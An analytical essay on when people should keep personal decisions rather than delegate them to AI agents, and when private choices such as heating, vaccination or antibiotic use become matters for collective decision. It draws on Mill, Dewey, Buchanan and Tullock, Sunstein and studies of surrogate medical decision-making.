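### Four reasons to decide for yourself

One reason for people to keep personal decisions is that making them lets people see their lives as their own. A person's life consists partly of what they have decided, such as becoming a nurse or moving abroad. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's way of living has value because it is their own, even if it isn't the best one available.

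But people also make a choice when they decide whom to rely on, and they don't always make good decisions about their own lives. In a survey that Ludwig and his co-authors cite, more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more when they were younger. Being the author of one's own life is a strong reason to keep the decisions that give it direction, but only a weak reason to keep most others, such as which brand of bandages to buy.

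People form some values only while making a decision, as the couple with the broken boiler did. Sunstein accepts that learning and developing one's own preferences can be reasons against choosing not to choose.

*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) argues that algorithms could help people make the choices they would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. A person's error is the difference between that choice and the one they actually make. Leaving people alone assumes that this error is close to zero. Enrolling every worker in a pension unless they opt out assumes that most people err in the same direction, by saving too little. Neither approach can help both a worker who should save more and one who should save less because they are about to be evicted.

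An algorithm could instead act as a "thought partner" that helps each person find their own *D\**. Ludwig and colleagues call this reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. They model the idea on a savings programme called Save More Tomorrow, in which a human adviser first asked workers what they could afford. Of 315 employees, 286 wanted the advice. Among those who met the adviser, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% agreed to start at their next pay rise, and 16% decided against an increase.

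Ludwig and colleagues care about the choice a person ends up with, and they say an algorithm could do much of the reflecting that leads to it. This makes sense for a savings rate, where a careful calculation might find an answer the worker would accept. It works less well where *D\** doesn't exist until the person has thought the matter through, because the algorithm has nothing to find. Ludwig and colleagues come close to this problem when they discuss a mother who is choosing a school and may not fully understand her own preferences and may need help reasoning them through. An agent can ask her good questions and visit forty school websites, but she has to take part in the thinking.

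Ludwig and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether a choice is really the person's own. The algorithm's designers could show a small random sample of users the same options with different wording and suggestions. If people keep to their choices, those choices are probably closer to what they would choose on reflection. Ludwig and colleagues call the test imperfect, and people who are merely stubborn would also do well on it.

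People also need practice to stay good at deciding. In a white paper summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Michael Schrage argues that delegating a decision always means choosing which kinds of judgement people practise. He imagines a tired finance chief who, at midnight, tells an agent to "clear the queue" of seventeen open decisions. The agent obeys, although in the morning the executive would have wanted to question some of them. Schrage suggests holding a proposed decision and the reasons for it until someone has reviewed both.

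His case rests on argument, with little direct evidence so far. Wheeler and colleagues cite a survey in which office workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. But people can put less effort into a task without getting worse at it.

Software can also improve judgement by giving people practice. Ludwig and colleagues describe a trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers, whose training included a simulator that put them in ambiguous situations and pointed out their errors. The training reduced their use of non-lethal force by 23%. The officers still made their own decisions on the street, so the trial doesn't show that people stay skilled when an agent decides for them.

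Practice matters more for decisions that come up often. Someone with diabetes decides every day what to eat and how much insulin to take, and will need those skills if a device fails. Hardly anyone chooses a cancer treatment often enough to get practice at it.

The last reason is that people owe an explanation to those their decisions affect. Suppose a woman decides that her father, who has dementia, should move into a nursing home. He and her brother may ask her why, and "the agent recommended it" is a poor answer.

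People are still responsible for decisions they delegate, as a head teacher is responsible for what the staff do. So the daughter could let an agent compare nursing homes, and even rank them, as long as she understands the reasons well enough to defend the choice or change it. People may easily overlook this responsibility when they delegate, since Wheeler and colleagues found that whether a decision affected people their respondents cared about had no independent effect on willingness to hand it over. When a health choice affects strangers, as with vaccination and antibiotics, it may not be one person's decision to make.

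### Advisers and autonomous agents

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks people should keep making nearly all decisions themselves. In a column for Gulf Times, he contrasts "AI as adviser", which gives people recommendations suited to their circumstances, with "autonomous AI", which decides on their behalf. He argues that people get a sense of purpose from making decisions and reflecting on the results, and that much of life is more about discovery than finding the best answer.

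He also worries about how agents would treat other people. Most buyers lack the nerve to push a supplier to breaking point, and many don't want to, but a company could train an agent never to give way. An adviser might recommend the same hard line, but a person would have to decide to follow that advice, and might have to face the supplier afterwards.

Acemoglu's adviser would preserve all four reasons for people to decide for themselves, but many useful agents fall between his two types. People learn little about themselves by approving each step of booking a blood test. Advice can also effectively make a decision for people, as it would if the couple saw quotes only from gas engineers. It therefore seems more important for people to understand the decisions that matter to them, and to be realistically able to choose otherwise, than to carry out every step themselves.

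### Choosing a treatment

A doctor normally needs informed consent before treating an adult who is able to decide. The doctor explains the treatment, its likely benefits and risks, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. The patient has to understand this well enough to weigh it, and then agree or refuse without pressure. Emergencies are the main exception.

Suppose a 61-year-old bus driver learns that he has a small, slow-growing prostate cancer. His doctors expect him to live about as long whether he has surgery now or has regular tests and treats the cancer only if it grows. Surgery could leave him incontinent or impotent. Monitoring would avoid those risks for now, but he would have to live with an untreated cancer and wait for test results every few months.

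An agent could collect a patient's records from two hospitals, notice that one never sent his scan, and book appointments around his shifts. It could also set out his treatment options side by side, with the risk of each side effect over the same number of years. He should go through that comparison with his doctor, because if the agent has left out an option such as radiotherapy, it has narrowed his choice without telling him.

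The agent could also rewrite the hospital's letters in plain language, which may help more than people expect. Ludwig and colleagues describe a study of New York court summonses, where 47% of recipients failed to appear. A clearer form reduced missed appearances by 7 percentage points, so some people had apparently missed court because they didn't understand the original form. When Ludwig and colleagues gave the old form to a language model, it produced a clear summary in seconds, but they didn't test whether the summary would bring more people to court.

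Checking medical records is another good job for an agent. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which the care orders in medical records matched patients' stated wishes in only 30.2% of cases. An agent that compared the two and told the patient about any difference would protect the patient's decision without making it for them.

But the bus driver has to decide how much he minds each risk. Long shifts without a toilet might make incontinence unbearable for him, or he might not be able to sleep while the cancer is still there. Sunstein favours a default when a matter is complex and unfamiliar, and an active choice when people understand it well and their situations differ, which helps to separate the driver's part of the decision from the doctors'. The medicine is unfamiliar to the driver, so he should rely on others' estimates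 of the risks, but he knows his job, his marriage and his fears better than any doctor does.

Suppose an agent has read years of a patient's messages and correctly predicts that he will choose monitoring. It still can't consent for him, just as a friend who knows you would lend them your car still has to ask before driving it away. Consent helps to find the treatment that suits the patient, and a better prediction can help with that. But consent also gives other people permission to do something to his body, which a prediction can't do.

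He may also be too frightened or tired to choose. Sunstein notes that hospitals and doctors often favour making patients choose, in the name of patient autonomy, but a patient who wants a recommendation should be able to get one. The driver can ask his doctor what she would do and follow her advice, and he could do the same with an agent. He would still need to know what he was agreeing to and be free to refuse. An operation he regrets could do him such serious and permanent harm that making sure of this is worth an hour's conversation, even if the agent is hardly ever wrong.

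Most health decisions are much smaller. An agent can renew a repeat prescription or pick the time of an eye test without asking. Changing the dose of a blood-pressure drug is somewhere in between. A doctor and patient might agree on a safe range and let the agent adjust the dose within it, but the agent should ask before going outside that range.

### When the patient can't decide

A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia can't consent, so someone else has to decide. Most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, who is normally a close relative if the patient hasn't named someone. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

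Surrogates often wrongly predict what treatment a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked the patients what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, such as a long coma, and asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were correct about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors were even less accurate.

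Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates were no better at predicting what patients wanted after talking with them. Later evidence is mixed. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, also concludes that planning ahead does not easily make partners more accurate. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, includes a small study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

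A surrogate's high accuracy may mean little when nearly all patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. But 195 of the patients wanted it, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates did no better than chance at predicting whether patients would join one kind of clinical trial, on which patients were divided.

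Surrogates sometimes choose differently than the patient would, partly because they can't entirely put their own wishes aside, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. A cautious wife may accept a treatment her husband would have refused, even though she wants to follow his wishes.

Shalowitz and colleagues therefore tried a simple rule based on what most Americans say they want. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. On a set of relatively easy cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. The rule used no information about the individual patients, and Shalowitz and colleagues expected a version that included factors like age and religion to beat the surrogates.

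An AI agent could go further and learn from the patient directly. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, trained an agent to speak for them. Each participant told it what made their life worth living, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then decided whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart in each of five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They saw the agent's recommendation only after deciding.

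Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of the 75 cases (86.7%). But in nine of those, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person agreed after reading its reasons. The agent matched people's first choices in only 56 cases (about 75%). Guessing the group's most common answer to each situation would have matched 53, so the agent had apparently learned little about what made each person different. The study was tiny, used a model that is now old, and had no predictions from relatives for comparison, so it doesn't show whether an agent would do better than a spouse.

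The nine changes of mind may have happened because the agent reminded people of something they cared about, or only because it was persuasive. Sim and colleagues could have learned more by asking people again a week later, or by showing them equally good reasons for the other choice, as in the test Ludwig and colleagues propose. Nine of the 15 participants also changed at least one of their stated preferences between situations, which supports the idea that people work out what they value while deciding.

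For now, an agent's prediction is best used as evidence for the person who decides. A daughter who is unsure whether her father would want a ventilator could read what he told his agent, and his reasons, before she answers the doctor. She would still make the decision, but she might feel less guilt about having to guess. Relatives often want to share the burden of deciding. In *Families’ Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making*, a 2025 survey of 60 people in Japan, 57 wanted both their own view and the doctor's to count.

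The case for giving an agent more authority is stronger when a patient has no one they trust to decide for them. Six of the 15 people in Singapore could not name such a person. If they lost the ability to speak for themselves, a doctor or public guardian who had never met them might have to decide, and a record of their conversations with an agent could be the best guide to their wishes. Some participants wanted the agent to defend those wishes if anyone disagreed, while others wanted a human to approve whatever it proposed. Human approval seems safer while nobody knows how accurate these agents are.

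Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether patients care more about which treatment they get or about who chooses it. A man might want his wife to decide, even if an agent would predict his wishes better, because she will have to live with the decision. Another man might want to spare his wife that burden. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in advance whether they prefer a surrogate or a statistical prediction. People could do the same for an AI agent. An agent can remind them to make this choice and write it down, but it shouldn't make it for them.

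## When does a private choice become a matter for collective decision?

A choice can affect other people, even one of them a great deal, without becoming a matter for collective decision. When the bus driver chooses between surgery and monitoring, his wife will worry about him, his employer may need another driver, and his insurer cares what the treatment costs. Hardly anyone would think his town should vote on that choice. Yet the town may well vote on his chimney smoke, which bothers each neighbour far less than his illness bothers his wife.

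### Harm to others

The best-known rule comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Society may force an adult to do something, or to stop, only "to prevent harm to others". In matters that concern only himself, other people may advise him, even when he doesn't want advice, but they must let him decide.

For Mill, harm to others gives society the authority to consider a rule, but doesn't by itself justify one. Society must then ask whether interfering would make people better off overall.

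Mill also answered the objection that almost every choice affects someone. He agreed that a man who ruins his health or wastes his money may hurt his family, his creditors and people who copy him. But he thought society should act only if there is definite damage, or a definite risk of it, or if the man fails in a particular duty. He thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, but that nobody should be punished merely for being drunk. In his view, a man who can't pay his debts because he lived extravagantly has wronged his creditors, but no more than if he had lost their money in a sensible investment. Mill thought society could bear vaguer losses, which hurt nobody in particular, for the sake of freedom.

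A British association that wanted to ban alcohol claimed a right to legislate whenever another person's behaviour invaded its members' "social rights". In *On Liberty*, Mill replied that this would give everyone a right to have everyone else behave perfectly, which could justify any interference. People still stretch the idea of harm in similar ways. According to the economics website Econlib, some count the envy that rich people arouse as an external effect, and defenders of drug prohibition tend to include users' own low earnings in the harm that drug use does to others.

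Economists also leave out effects that work only through prices, under a definition by Jean-Jacques Laffont quoted by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government. If a new bakery undercuts an old one, the old baker may suffer badly, but his customers get cheaper bread. Smoke in a neighbour's bedroom gives no one else a similar benefit.

These limits leave the decision about treatment to the bus driver, but they also make it hard to object to his heater. One heater does no harm that any particular neighbour would notice, so it looks like the vague kind of loss that Mill thought society should put up with, even though a thousand heaters can make the air bad for everyone.

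Mill discussed a similar problem with Sunday work. Workers feared that if everyone worked on Sunday, they would all do seven days' work for six days' wages. Mill accepted that the law might stop most industry for one day a week, because a worker could hardly take the day off unless the others did too. He rejected laws against Sunday amusements, since one man's visit to a museum doesn't force his neighbour to go.

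### One heater and a thousand heaters

Suppose a town has 1,000 households, and each can save $100 by buying a dirtier heater. Each dirty heater does $300 of damage to health and property over its life, spread evenly across the town, so it costs every household 30 cents. A household therefore gains $99.70 by buying one. But if every household buys one, each saves $100 and suffers $300 of damage, which leaves it $200 worse off than if nobody had.

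| Households with a dirty heater | Effect on each of them | Effect on each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$99.70 | −$0.30 |
| 300 | +$10 | −$90 |
| 600 | −$80 | −$180 |
| 1,000 | −$200 | (none left) |

This is a social dilemma, in which each person does best by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. A household gains $99.70 by adding a dirty heater, however many the town already has. Once there are 334, even their owners are worse off than if nobody had one, but no owner can gain by switching back alone.

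A personal agent that does its job well will find the cheaper, dirty heater and buy it. If it chose the clean one without being asked, it would cost its principal $99.70 to benefit the neighbours. So making agents more loyal or more competent won't solve the problem, and might make it worse. If only 300 households would have found the dirty heater by themselves, the town would have lost $60,000. If agents find it for everyone, the town loses $200,000. This happens without any agent making a mistake, because each household keeps the savings from its own heater while its neighbours bear most of the costs.

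A household could tell its agent to buy the clean heater anyway. This would be generous, because the household would give up $99.70 to spare the others a total of $299.70. But a household can also buy the dirty heater and then vote to ban it without hypocrisy, since buying the clean one alone costs it $99.70, while a ban that applies to everyone is worth $200 to it.

The size of the group also matters. If only two households shared the air, each would bear $150 of the damage from its own dirty heater, more than the $100 saved by buying it, so both would buy clean ones without any rule. With more than three households, the dirty heater becomes the better buy for each.

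The amount of damage also matters. If each dirty heater did only $60 of damage, the neighbours would still breathe some smoke, but every household would be $40 better off if all of them bought one. A ban would then make the whole town poorer. Both cases involve an external effect, so a town has to compare the total damage with the total saving to know whether it has a problem worth solving.

### How people become a public

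In *The Public and Its Problems*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1927) distinguishes the consequences of a dealing for the people who take part from its indirect consequences for everyone else. A conversation is private if it affects only the two speakers, but not if they are merchants planning to monopolise a market. For Dewey, a public consists of everyone affected so much by indirect consequences that someone needs to deal with those consequences systematically.

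His example is the blood feud. Before there were courts, a man who suffered an injury took his own revenge, and it was nobody else's business. But friends and relatives joined in on both sides, and a quarrel could last for generations. This endangered families who had taken no part, so they set up ways of making peace, such as agreed compensation. The original injury had not changed, but people had seen how far its effects could spread.

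Dewey's account handles the heaters better than Mill's because it covers the combined effects of many people's actions. Everyone who breathes the smoke belongs to the public, even though no single purchase noticeably harmed them. Dewey's account also explains why the two households need no rule. He thought families and small villages rarely need officials, because people there see directly how their actions affect one another.

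Dewey answers the objection that almost every choice affects someone by saying that a public forms only around consequences that are extensive, lasting and serious. An ugly front door may annoy the whole street, but the annoyance isn't serious. This doesn't settle how serious an effect has to be. The blog post *Dewey's Functional Description of Democracy* (emptywheel, 2021) argues that people can always claim that other people's actions are a problem, and that Dewey doesn't help us decide which of these problems to hand to the state.

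This complaint is fair, and Dewey would have accepted most of it. He did not think any rule fixed in advance could define what the state should handle, and thought each society had to find out by experiment. His definition also depends on people noticing the consequences. People in a town can breathe harmful smoke for years before anyone connects it with their coughing, so the harm can exist long before a public organises to deal with it.

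Dewey also warned that new technology can change who is affected by what, while the institutions for dealing with those effects stay the same. Suppose a clinic puts cancelled appointments online at midnight. Patients used to look for them over breakfast, but now personal agents take them all within seconds. Each agent has served its principal well, but patients without an agent wait weeks longer. They may not know why, and they have no meeting or committee where they can raise the problem.

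### Decisions nobody took

In the 1950s, a passenger railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost money and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) tells the story and quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who called the problem the "tyranny of small decisions". The market can add up a hundred people's small choices into one large result that the same people might have voted against if asked.

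For example, using invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people usually drive to Ithaca, but each would pay $20 a year on top of fares to have a train available when it snows. Together they would pay an extra $20,000 a year, so a line that loses $15,000 a year is worth keeping. But the railway can charge only for journeys, so it can't collect that money, and the line closes.

An AI travel agent would repeat the passengers' mistake more consistently. If travelers asked it each morning for the best way to reach Ithaca, it would recommend the car on every dry day. Each recommendation would be right for that day's trip, but nobody would have asked the agent whether the town should have a railway.

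As with the heaters, individual choices about the railway added up badly, but here the people who made them lost something they wanted to keep themselves, without needing to pollute anything or hurt a stranger. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) applies Kahn's idea to the loss of farmland, acid rain and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades. A county can lose its farms as owners sell single fields for housing, even if none of them decided that it should have no farms.

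Almost every purchase contributes to some larger result, though, and few people want a vote on which café survives. Kahn claimed only that people wouldn't necessarily have voted for the result, so someone still has to show that they would have voted against it. The dismay in Ithaca is weak evidence, because people could complain about the closure without paying to keep the line open. A vote on a tax to fund the line would have been better evidence. Such a vote also seems more worthwhile when the result is hard to reverse. Someone else can open a café next month, but a town that has lost its railway may never get it back.

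Living Economics, an educational website, argues that people chose cars one at a time but never chose between a country built around cars and roads and one that had spent some of the money on better trains. Only a government can offer voters a choice that large, and it often fails to because it lacks foresight or listens to special interests.

### What it costs to decide together

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compare what a person can expect to lose if everyone acts alone, if people make voluntary agreements, or if the group decides. They argue that the group should decide a matter only when that gives the smallest expected loss.

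Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a colleague's car. Its colour may well affect you, but you would probably put up with an ugly one, because a rule about car colours would apply to your own car too. Traffic lights are better decided collectively, because drivers can't negotiate with everyone they meet at a crossing, chaos would cause serious losses, and a poor decision about one set of lights does little harm. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that an external effect is not enough to justify a collective decision, and that people could remove all such effects by bargaining if reaching agreement took no time or effort.

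Buchanan and Tullock set out two costs of deciding together in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. First, a member may lose when others make a decision that goes against that member's interests. Buchanan and Tullock call these losses external costs, like the damage from a neighbour's smoke. External costs fall as the share of members who must agree rises, and disappear if everyone must agree, because nobody would knowingly consent to a loss. Second, members spend time and effort reaching agreement. These decision costs rise with the share who must agree, very steeply near unanimity, when any single member can hold out for a better deal.

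Let *x* be the share of members who must agree. Suppose, for illustration, that one member's external costs are 100(1 − *x*)² and decision costs are 50*x*². The total is lowest when raising *x* a little adds as much to decision costs as it takes off external costs, which means 100*x* = 200(1 − *x*), or *x* = 2/3. External costs are then 11.1 and decision costs 22.2, for a total of 33.3.

Now suppose that AI agents halve the decision costs, to 25*x*², perhaps by summarising long documents, finding where people disagree and drafting compromises. The best share then rises to 0.8 and the total falls to 20.

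| Share who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Total with decision costs halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| 2/3 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 4/5 | 4.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 |
| Everyone | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

Suppose that leaving the matter to private choice costs this member 25. Before agents, even the best collective rule cost 33.3, so the member would rather put up with the neighbours' behaviour. With agents, the best rule costs 20, so the member would rather decide together. The smoke or other nuisance does as much damage as before, and the matter has moved from private to collective only because decision costs have fallen. A cut of just over a third in those costs would have been enough.

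The voting rule also affects the answer. Even with decision costs halved, the group does better than private choice only if more than 60% of its members, but not all of them, must agree. A town that settles everything by a bare majority should still leave this matter to private choice. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a bare majority and thought 51% hardly better than 49%.

The example understates how hard unanimity can be. Buchanan and Tullock thought that getting everyone in a large group to agree might be practically impossible, whereas 50*x*² makes it difficult but possible. Their model also assumes that members don't know whether they will be on the winning or the losing side of future votes, so each wants a rule that is fair to both. They admitted that the model has little relevance to a society split into fixed camps, where one side expects to win every time.

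### Is less discussion a saving?

Whether halving decision costs is a real gain depends on what people stop doing. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock attribute most of these costs to strategic bargaining. Each member hides what they would accept to try to get a larger share, and this effort adds nothing to what the group has to divide. If agents end this bargaining, nobody loses anything of value.

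People also use meetings to find things out. A man who lives on a hill above the smoke might learn at a meeting that a child in the valley has asthma, and change his mind about the heaters. Like the couple with the broken boiler, residents may not know what they want until they have talked. If agents replace that conversation, the time saved is easy to measure, but the town may make a worse decision.

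In the model, worse decisions mean higher external costs. Suppose the town keeps a two-thirds rule after agents have halved its decision costs, bringing the total to 22.2. If members then vote on proposals they don't understand, and external costs rise by more than a quarter, the total goes above 25 and the town would have done better to leave the matter private. Unanimity wouldn't protect people either, because they can consent to a loss they don't recognise.

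Buchanan and Tullock point out that if all that mattered were keeping down the time and effort of reaching a decision, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule, because a dictator needs nobody's agreement. Reaching decisions easily is therefore no sign that a group is deciding well.

Not every discussion is worth preserving. People follow routines for most of their own choices so they don't have to think about each one, and a town can do the same with its rubbish collection day. Long meetings also favour people with free evenings. If an agent gives a nurse on night shifts a fair summary of a debate about heating, it saves her three hours and may also give her a say she would otherwise not have had.

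It seems reasonable to count the time as saved if people understand the decision about as well as they would have without agents. A town could check this by asking a few dozen randomly chosen residents to explain the reason for a new rule and the main objection to it. If hardly anyone can, the agents have probably cut discussion that would have helped people understand the rule, as well as the haggling.

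### Vaccines and antibiotics

Even choices about health, which seem most clearly to concern only the person who makes them, can affect other people because infections spread. Buchanan and Tullock mention the pools of water where mosquitoes breed. A household that leaves one in its garden puts the whole street at risk of bites and disease, and clearing it protects the neighbours as much as the owner.

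The choice to vaccinate can be private for one disease and shared for another. Tetanus doesn't pass from person to person, so an adult who refuses the vaccine risks mainly their own health. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known. If each case would infect *R* other people in a population without immunity, an outbreak dies out once the immune share exceeds 1 − 1/*R*, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. A common estimate of *R* for measles is 12 to 18. At 15, about 93.3% of people must be immune for an outbreak to die out.

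In a community of 1,000 where 960 people are immune to measles, one more person refusing the vaccine makes hardly any difference. Thirty more lower the number immune to 930, and measles can spread again, though as with the heaters, no single family caused the outbreak. The disease can then reach babies too young for the vaccine and people whose immune systems are too weak for it.

A child vaccinated against measles gets most of the protection, whereas a household gets almost none of the benefit of clean heating. A loyal agent would therefore normally recommend the vaccination and book it. The dilemma arises mainly when nearly everyone else is immune, because the child is then unlikely to be exposed to measles and the parents may decide that the vaccination isn't worth a sore arm and an afternoon off work.

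Because the risk is shared, a community has good reason to decide how much protection it wants. That doesn't mean it should force anyone to be vaccinated, since putting a vaccine into someone's body is a much greater intrusion than telling them what heater to buy. Many parents who miss a vaccination appointment have forgotten it or can't get away from work. Agents that remind them and find a Saturday clinic might make enough people immune without compulsion. Following Mill, the community should ask whether refusal harms others and whether force would do more good than these milder measures.

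Antibiotics make the conflict sharper, because the patient can gain from a choice that harms other people. Each course of treatment kills the bacteria that are sensitive to the drug and can leave resistant ones to multiply and spread. The benefit easily justifies that risk for a patient with blood poisoning, but not for one with a cold, since antibiotics don't work on viruses. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a sinus infection that would probably clear up by itself but might clear up a day sooner with treatment.

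Suppose a woman with such an infection tells her agent that she wants to be well by Thursday. The agent could find the online clinic that prescribes antibiotics most readily and book her a consultation. She may get well a day sooner, and her contribution to resistance is too small to measure. If millions of agents do the same, the drug may stop working for patients with blood poisoning, many of whom live in other countries. The public that Dewey described would then extend far beyond any town or state that could make a rule for it.

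The decision about antibiotics has to be divided among the community, doctors and patients. The community can decide which illnesses justify using a drug whose effectiveness everyone shares, and doctors can apply that rule to each patient. The patient can still refuse the drug, or choose between two that the rule allows. An agent should help her with those choices, but it shouldn't search for a doctor who will ignore the rule.

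Under shared insurance, a person who eats badly may raise everyone's premiums, but if that were enough to make a choice collective, the community would have a say in every meal. Mill said that if society punishes adults for neglecting themselves, he would rather it did so openly for their own good than on the pretext that they owe society their health. People who agree to share the cost of illness presumably know that others will sometimes live unwisely, but people who share a drug haven't agreed to let anyone overuse it until it stops working.

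### The dangers of deciding together

A collective decision can do the same kind of damage it was meant to prevent. Suppose a town votes on a road that would cost each of its 1,000 households $80 in tax. The road is worth $100 to each of the 501 households in the east and nothing to the others. The eastern households are a decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle the decision. They vote for the road and gain $20 each, while the other 499 households lose $80 each. The town as a whole is $29,900 worse off.

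Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Range and Extent of Collective Action* that simple majority voting tends to produce too much public spending because the winning coalition gets the benefits while everyone shares the bill. They compare an unwanted tax with factory smoke that dirties someone's laundry, since in both cases a person is harmed by a decision they didn't make. Their model assumes that people vote in their own interest, so it probably exaggerates the waste where voters care about one another, though even a sensible rule can be unfair to a minority.

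The heating rule can leave some households worse off if the smoke doesn't spread evenly. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 households live on the hill and breathe none of it, while the 800 in the valley suffer $375 of damage each. Banning dirty heaters makes every valley household $275 better off and every hill household $100 worse off, for an overall gain of $200,000. The valley households could fully compensate the hill households by paying $25 each, but they also have enough votes to pass the ban without compensating them.

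Majorities are most dangerous when they decide what is good for other people. Mill thought they were more often right than wrong about how people should treat one another, because they are then judging their own interests. When they judge someone else's private life, they are as likely to be wrong as right, and often consider only their own tastes. His example was the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power. A group can partly protect against this by agreeing to act only on definite damage to others, but a majority that dislikes an activity can usually find some damage to blame on it.

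Dewey explained why people need governments, but he also warned that officials misjudge consequences, that people seek power for its own sake, and that mistakes can become fixed in laws that do more harm than the original problem. People can also make collective decisions without a government. In *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, the political theorist Michael Taylor observes that most economists who write about public goods, such as clean air, assume that only the state can make up for people's failure to provide them voluntarily. Yet Buchanan and Tullock mention villages that organise their own fire brigades. Residents of a smoky street might similarly agree on how to heat their homes, and then only the people who breathe the smoke would decide.

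Delay is another drawback, and protecting minorities tends to increase it. In some American towns, the owners of 20% of the nearby property can block a change to what someone may build. This prevents a bare majority from ruining their street, but it also lets a stubborn few delay everyone else. Suppose 50 households a year replace their heating with dirty heaters while the town argues. After four years the town has 200 of them, which will cost it $40,000 more than they save. A new rule may not apply to heaters people have already installed.

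Some rules also require much more intrusion to enforce than others. An official can check which heaters the shops sell without entering anyone's home. To limit the hours that people run their heaters, the town would need a meter in every house and someone to read it. Mill would have said that a rule for shops still restricts buyers, since he thought that banning the sale of wine interfered with drinkers as much as banning them from drinking it. But the heater rule takes less away from people than a ban on wine would, because a household that has to buy the cleaner heater can still keep its house warm.

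## Can an agent learn a person's environmental and social values from what they buy?

A household might buy a dirty heater and then vote to ban such heaters. An agent that learned only from the household's purchases would have no record of the vote, and would wrongly conclude that the household doesn't care about smoke.

### How an agent reads a shopping history

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) describes this method, in which a person who picks one thing and rejects another is said to have "revealed" a preference for the first. An agent that can see someone's past orders can apply the same method to thousands of choices.

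Take a shopper who buys a dozen eggs a week. Ordinary eggs cost $1.79 and cage-free ones $2.79. If she always buys the ordinary ones, cage-free eggs are apparently worth less than an extra $1 to her. If she switches when a sale cuts the difference to 20 cents, they are worth at least 20 cents extra. Real shoppers are less consistent, so an agent would work with probabilities. A common model gives the chance that she buys cage-free eggs as

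*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*v* − *d*)/*s*))

Here *d* is the price difference, *v* is the difference at which she is equally likely to buy either kind, and *s* measures how erratic her choices are. If she buys cage-free eggs 10% of the time when they cost $1 more and 60% of the time when they cost 20 cents more, then *v* is about 32 cents and *s* about 31 cents. The agent can then predict how often she will buy them at any other price difference, which is good enough for doing her shopping.

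The 32 cents is a poor measure of how much she cares about hens, though. It reflects all her reasons for buying cage-free eggs, such as their taste or a belief that they are healthier. It also depends on her income, because someone with little money may care a great deal and still buy the cheaper eggs. And it covers only what shops sell, which doesn't include rules about how farmers must keep their hens.

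Three shoppers could buy the same ordinary eggs for different reasons. Ruth doesn't mind how hens live. Omar cares a lot, but thinks one carton more or less changes nothing. Lena cares too, and believes that "farm fresh" on the box means the hens roam outdoors. An agent that keeps buying these eggs serves Ruth well and may serve Omar well, but it would be wrong to conclude from Omar's purchases that he opposes a law to protect hens. Lena would want to know what the label means. More receipts like these won't help the agent tell the three apart, so it has to learn their reasons some other way.

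### What people want for themselves and for the community

The philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguishes between consumer preferences, which are what people want for themselves at a given price, and citizen judgements, which are their views about what the community should do, supported by reasons they can offer to others. Sagoff says he loves his car and hates the bus, yet votes for politicians who promise to tax petrol to pay for public transport.

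Sagoff's best-known example is Mineral King, a near-wilderness valley in California's Sierra Nevada. In the 1960s the United States Forest Service chose Walt Disney Enterprises to develop it. Disney planned a $35 million ski resort for 14,000 visitors a day, and the state proposed a 20-mile highway to reach it. Sagoff asked his students how many had visited the valley, or thought they would if it stayed undeveloped, and about six raised their hands. Many more said they would go if Disney built the resort. But when he asked whether the government was right to let Disney build it, nearly all the students thought the plan was appalling and that the Forest Service had betrayed the public's trust.

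An agent with the students' travel histories might correctly predict that many of them would book a room at the resort, but it would be badly wrong to infer that they wanted the resort built.

A show of hands in a classroom is weak evidence. The students gave up nothing by condemning the resort, and their teacher was making a point. Their answers are also consistent with a single set of preferences. A student might most prefer a wild valley that she doesn't visit, then a resort that she visits, and lastly a resort that she doesn't visit. Once Disney has built the resort, she can choose only between going and staying away, so she goes. When Sagoff asks about the lease, she can choose the wild valley, and does, but her agent has never seen her make that kind of choice.

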